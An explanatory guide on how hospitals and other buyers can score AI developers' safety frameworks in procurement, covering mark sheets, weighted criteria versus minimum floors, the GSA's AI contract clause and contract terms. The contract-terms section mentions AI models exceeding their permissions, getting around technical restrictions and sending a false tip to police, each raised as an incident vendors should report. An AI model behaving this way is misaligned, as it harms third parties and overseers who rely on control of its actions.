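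OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would earn about 8 of the 12 marks for text. It gets 2 for covering the company's frontier models and 2 for the board's power to reverse management's decisions. It gets 1 on each of the other four questions because it defines severe harm but gives no probability, only some of its thresholds describe observable results, it sets no pass mark for safeguards, and it lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's release. Mistral would get zero because it has no published framework.

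Eight marks out of 12 is far more generous than the 33% SaferAI gave OpenAI, because the sheet only has to distinguish between vendors a hospital could choose. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found no developer that would have earned 2 marks on question 2.

A precise but lenient promise, such as xAI's old limit on dishonesty, can score well on the sheet. Staff should write the actual number beside the mark and take a mark off if they would be embarrassed to defend that number to a patient.

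### When a published scorecard is enough

Published scores can replace the text questions if the graders assessed the version now in force and the gap between the developers is large. Of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI still has the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, and it is rewriting that version. The Future of Life Institute's July grades are more current, but they do not cover Anthropic's and xAI's latest versions.

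A small charity with an hour to spare could use a cruder scale, giving 3 points to a developer near the top of both scorecards, 2 to one in the middle, 1 to one near the bottom and 0 to one without a framework. This ignores small differences in rank, which change too easily to matter. The charity would still have to find out which model the product uses, because no scorecard of developers shows that.

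### Five points or a floor

Suppose the hospital gives the framework 5 points out of 100. Vendor A scores 90 of the other 95 points, but the developer behind its product has no framework. Vendor B scores 84 of the other 95 points and 4 for its developer's framework. Earning those 4 points would require 16 marks on the sheet.

A: 90 + 0 = 90

B: 84 + 4 = 88

A wins by two points. If the hospital instead requires at least 2 points for the framework, it excludes A and buys from B.

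With the weighted criterion, the hospital accepts a weaker framework in exchange for a better product. B would overtake A only if the framework were worth more than about 7.3 points and the other scores shrank in proportion. At 10 points, B would win 87.6 to 85.3. With the floor, the hospital refuses that exchange, so it would exclude A even if A had a perfect score on everything else and B had 50.

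Whether that refusal makes sense depends on where A's six-point lead comes from. If A is cheaper, the floor costs the hospital money. If A's letters contain fewer wrong drug doses, the floor exposes patients to more errors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A single hospital has so little influence on developers that the weighted criterion is usually the better choice. A purchasing group for hundreds of hospitals has a stronger case for a floor, since a developer might publish a framework to remain eligible. The group should announce the floor well in advance so that developers have time to respond.

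A floor also makes small marking errors matter more. A floor of 2 points requires 8 marks, so a vendor with 7 is excluded, and one disputed clause could decide the contract. A floor on question 1 alone is easier to defend, because people seldom disagree about whether a developer has published a framework.

### How voluntary schemes become conditions of sale

American federal agencies can choose between the same two approaches. Tillipman uses the term "discriminator" for a criterion that only improves a vendor's rating. Tillipman argues that a discriminator is often more powerful than a floor at first, because vendors adapt before anyone announces a requirement. The agency can later turn the discriminator into a floor.

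Tillipman applies this to an executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But the large developers want federal business, and Tillipman describes three ways in which purchasing could make participation compulsory in practice:

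- Congress could pass a purchasing law, as it did for accessible technology.
- The White House could have its budget office and the agencies write participation into purchasing rules.
- A single agency could give credit for participation in a tender, or a main contractor could demand it from its suppliers.

One precedent is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. It began as guidance from the White House budget office but soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later put it into law. Another is CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, which grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. Contractors' objections narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years, but the Pentagon can now require a specified CMMC level in its contracts.

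Neither precedent proves that the AI scheme will develop the same way. But federal purchasing staff have much the same problem as the hospital. They can't test a frontier model themselves, so they have good reason to rely on a central body that can.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Tillipman stresses that the label is a warning about a model's abilities, not a seal of approval, so a hospital that sees it in a sales brochure should give the vendor no credit for it. Because the test is classified, vendors and buyers also can't examine the standard. Tillipman would prefer a published method, accredited outside assessors and a confidential annex for the details of threats. Private buyers could use the results too.

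### What the GSA's AI clause asks for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, put a contract clause for language models into effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations when a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

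GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March and covering AI systems in general, could have worked against safety frameworks. The law firm Baker Botts quotes a provision under which an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A voluntary safety framework could easily count as one of those policies, and the filters a developer installs to comply with it would cause such refusals. The second draft, in June, dropped the provision, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

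The final clause contains some protections a safety-minded buyer would want. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can run its own automated tests, including for safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. MeriTalk adds that the model must give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight, and that products that work through intermediate steps must record a summary of those steps.

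The clause does not appear to require any information about safety frameworks. FedScoop and MeriTalk do not mention them, and neither do two more detailed legal summaries, the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The requirement to report weaker guardrails comes closest, but it concerns the model the government is using, so a contractor would probably have nothing to report if the developer deleted its stopping commitment without changing the model.

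Federal buyers do collect other information about how developers work. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires vendors to tell agencies how their models are built, trained or modified, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The memo is meant to keep ideological bias out of federal AI, and FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that the GSA can still request documents and testing methods related to that aim. An agency that can ask a vendor how it tests for bias could presumably also ask how the model's developer tests whether the model can help with biological weapons.

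Advice for other public buyers has a similar gap. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* suggests dozens of points to check, including known failure modes, certificates, incident response and a vendor's openness about updates, but the developer's safety framework is not among them. Some company or public body may already score frameworks without publishing its criteria, but neither the GSA nor the Partnership offers an example of scoring them that a hospital could copy.

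### The cost to competition

Setting a minimum for question 1 would exclude products built on models from Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, none of which had published a framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July. With fewer bidders, the hospital may pay more. It would also depend more on the remaining developers, which matters if the government suspends one of their models again.

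New software companies would suffer less than new model developers. A start-up with five employees can meet the floor by building on a model whose developer has a framework. A new model developer has to write its own, and the outside checks in question 8 are expensive. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 6 to 12% of annual revenue for a developer with $5 million in revenue, but at most 0.003% for one with $20 billion.

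Small software companies still have to get answers from much larger suppliers. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to a federal agency. Under the GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision, even though its only agreement with that provider was a click-through contract it could not negotiate. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, warned that many smaller businesses may not know enough about their supply chains to certify this. In August, PSC (2026), a contractors' group, was still asking the GSA to reduce compliance burdens it thought could be disproportionate.

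Strict terms can also drive away the largest developers. Baker Botts pointed out that federal sales are a small part of some AI companies' revenue, so those companies might have given up the sales rather than accept the March terms. The government would then have bought from smaller and less capable vendors.

A buyer can reduce these drawbacks without dropping the criterion. Length earns no marks on the sheet, so a new developer could do well with a few precise pages. The buyer could also award the contract on condition that the developer publishes a framework within six months. It should not make an outside audit a minimum requirement until more developers can afford one.

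### Four hard purchases

If a software vendor builds its application on another firm's model, the hospital should score the model developer's framework, even if the vendor has an excellent policy. If the product uses several models, the most capable one should normally determine the score, because it is the most likely to have dangerous abilities. For example, if the assistant drafts letters with a frontier model and detects the patient's language with a tiny one, the lack of a framework for the tiny model should not lower the vendor's score.

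A vendor may reply that it doesn't control the model, but the GSA holds contractors responsible for meeting its clause's requirements even when another company does, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Contractors can support their checks on subcontractors with existing certificates and signed statements, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). On the score sheet, a signed statement that the developer "takes safety seriously" is worth no marks, but a link to the clause in question may be worth 2.

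An open-weight model whose developer has no framework scores zero on the sheet, so it loses 5 points under the weighted criterion and is ruled out under a floor. The hospital may still have good reasons to want it. If the vendor runs the model on the hospital's own computers, patient data never leaves the building and the developer can't switch the model off. If the vendor downloaded the model free of charge, the hospital's money may not reach the developer, which weakens the public argument for penalising the product.

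During the debate on the GSA's clause, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", FedScoop reports. The GSA largely took this approach and now applies its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. That is sensible for protecting data, since a developer can't leak data it never receives. It doesn't work for a safety framework, because the developer decided to release the weights to everyone, including criminals, before the hospital had any data to protect.

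A purchasing group that sets a minimum standard could allow a written exception if the vendor supplies a named laboratory's tests of the same weights the hospital would receive. Those results stay relevant longer than tests of an online model, because nobody can quietly change a file that the hospital already holds. The exception should lapse if the vendor retrains or replaces the model.

Suppose the hospital wants a program for a low-risk task, such as sorting incoming mail by department, and the program uses a small model far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The model's developer has little reason to write a policy on catastrophic risk. The hospital should ask for evidence of the model's size and abilities, leave out the framework criterion for that vendor, and score it on the other 95 points. A vendor that earns 90 of those points would score 90 ÷ 95, or about 94.7%.

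The exemption has to depend on the model. A mail sorter built on GPT-6 Astra does a harmless job, but the hospital's payment still supports the developer of a model with Critical hacking abilities. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations can help identify the largest models, but smaller models are becoming more capable, so a model below the threshold isn't necessarily harmless.

A developer might get full marks on the first nine questions for its written framework, and an auditor might then confirm that it skipped the promised tests before a release and hid the fact. A zero on question 10 would still leave it with 18 marks, or 4.5 points, which is far too high.

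The hospital should therefore also cancel the marks for every promise that depended on the missing tests. Here those are the capability thresholds, the safeguard pass marks and the published results, worth 6 marks in all, which leaves the developer with 12 marks, or 3 points. If the evidence suggests that executives routinely ignore the framework, the hospital should cancel all the marks for its text.

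Allegations need more caution. California has not yet proved its allegations about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI disclosed the attack and tightened its controls, so 1 mark on question 10 is reasonable for now. A developer with no known breach gets the same mark, because giving OpenAI a lower one would reward companies for keeping quiet. The hospital should mark the question again once a court has ruled.

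### Terms to put in the contract

A score describes the developer on the day of purchase, but the contract can require the vendor to report later changes and allow the hospital to end the contract if those changes are serious. The GSA's clause is a useful model for several of these terms, although it was written mainly to protect data.

| Term | What a hospital could ask for | Nearest term in the GSA's clause | Who can probably get it |
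| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework changes | Both versions within 7 days of the vendor learning of a change, with weakened clauses marked | 7 days for weaker guardrails; 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model | Most buyers that negotiate, because the texts are public |
| Risk reports | Each public report within 10 days; confidential versions where the developer agrees | Documents and testing methods related to bias, on request | Most buyers for public reports; governments and very large customers for confidential ones |
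| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of a data breach, a serious failure of safeguards or an agent exceeding its permissions | 72 hours, with daily updates, for incidents that may affect government data | Most buyers for data breaches; larger buyers for the rest |
| Exit | Data export, help with moving, and no penalty for leaving after certain events | Data export in standard formats; suspension at any time | Most buyers for export; larger buyers for exit without penalty |

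The vendor should have to report framework changes even if the product stays the same. Otherwise the hospital might not hear about a change like Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which did not alter any model already on sale. If the vendor plans to replace the model, the hospital needs notice beforehand so that it can assess the new developer's framework and repeat its own trial.

The definition of an incident needs particular care. The GSA's definition covers events that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police put no customer's data at risk, so a hospital that copied this definition would not hear about a similar event. The hospital could add any known case in which the product's model, at the developer or at another customer, got around a technical restriction or took a serious action without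 permission.

A vendor can report only what it knows, and no contract with a software vendor would have helped Anthropic find the false tip sooner. The 72-hour limit should therefore start when the vendor learns of an incident, and the vendor should also have to ask the developer about incidents every three months.

The hospital should list the events that allow it to leave the contract without penalty. They could include the developer withdrawing its framework, a court or auditor confirming a serious breach, and the vendor switching to a model whose developer scores below 2 points. The hospital could first give the vendor 90 days to move the product to another model. Asking for these terms is more realistic than asking the vendor to guarantee that the developer will follow its framework.

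An exit right is of little use if the hospital has no alternative to switch to. The Legal 500 advises federal contractors to arrange data exports and deletion before the contract starts, since leaving them until the end can make them expensive or technically impracticable. Before signing, the hospital could also have the vendor demonstrate the assistant on a second developer's model. If a developer retires a model, the GSA's supplier must make its best efforts to provide the successor.

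The federal government can get terms that nobody else can. Its clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including click-through agreements. But even the GSA softened its terms between March and September, when it dropped a ban on foreign AI components and narrowed the range of incidents contractors must report. A regional health service or a large bank can probably negotiate most of the terms in the table with a software vendor, and may be able to get some confidential documents from the developer.

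A single hospital has the most leverage while vendors are still competing for its contract. It should put the terms in the tender and ask each bidder to accept or refuse them in writing, because the winner has much less reason to agree afterwards. A clinic that buys a standard subscription online will probably get none of these terms, but it can pay by the month, keep its own copies of letters, and cancel if the developer abandons its framework.
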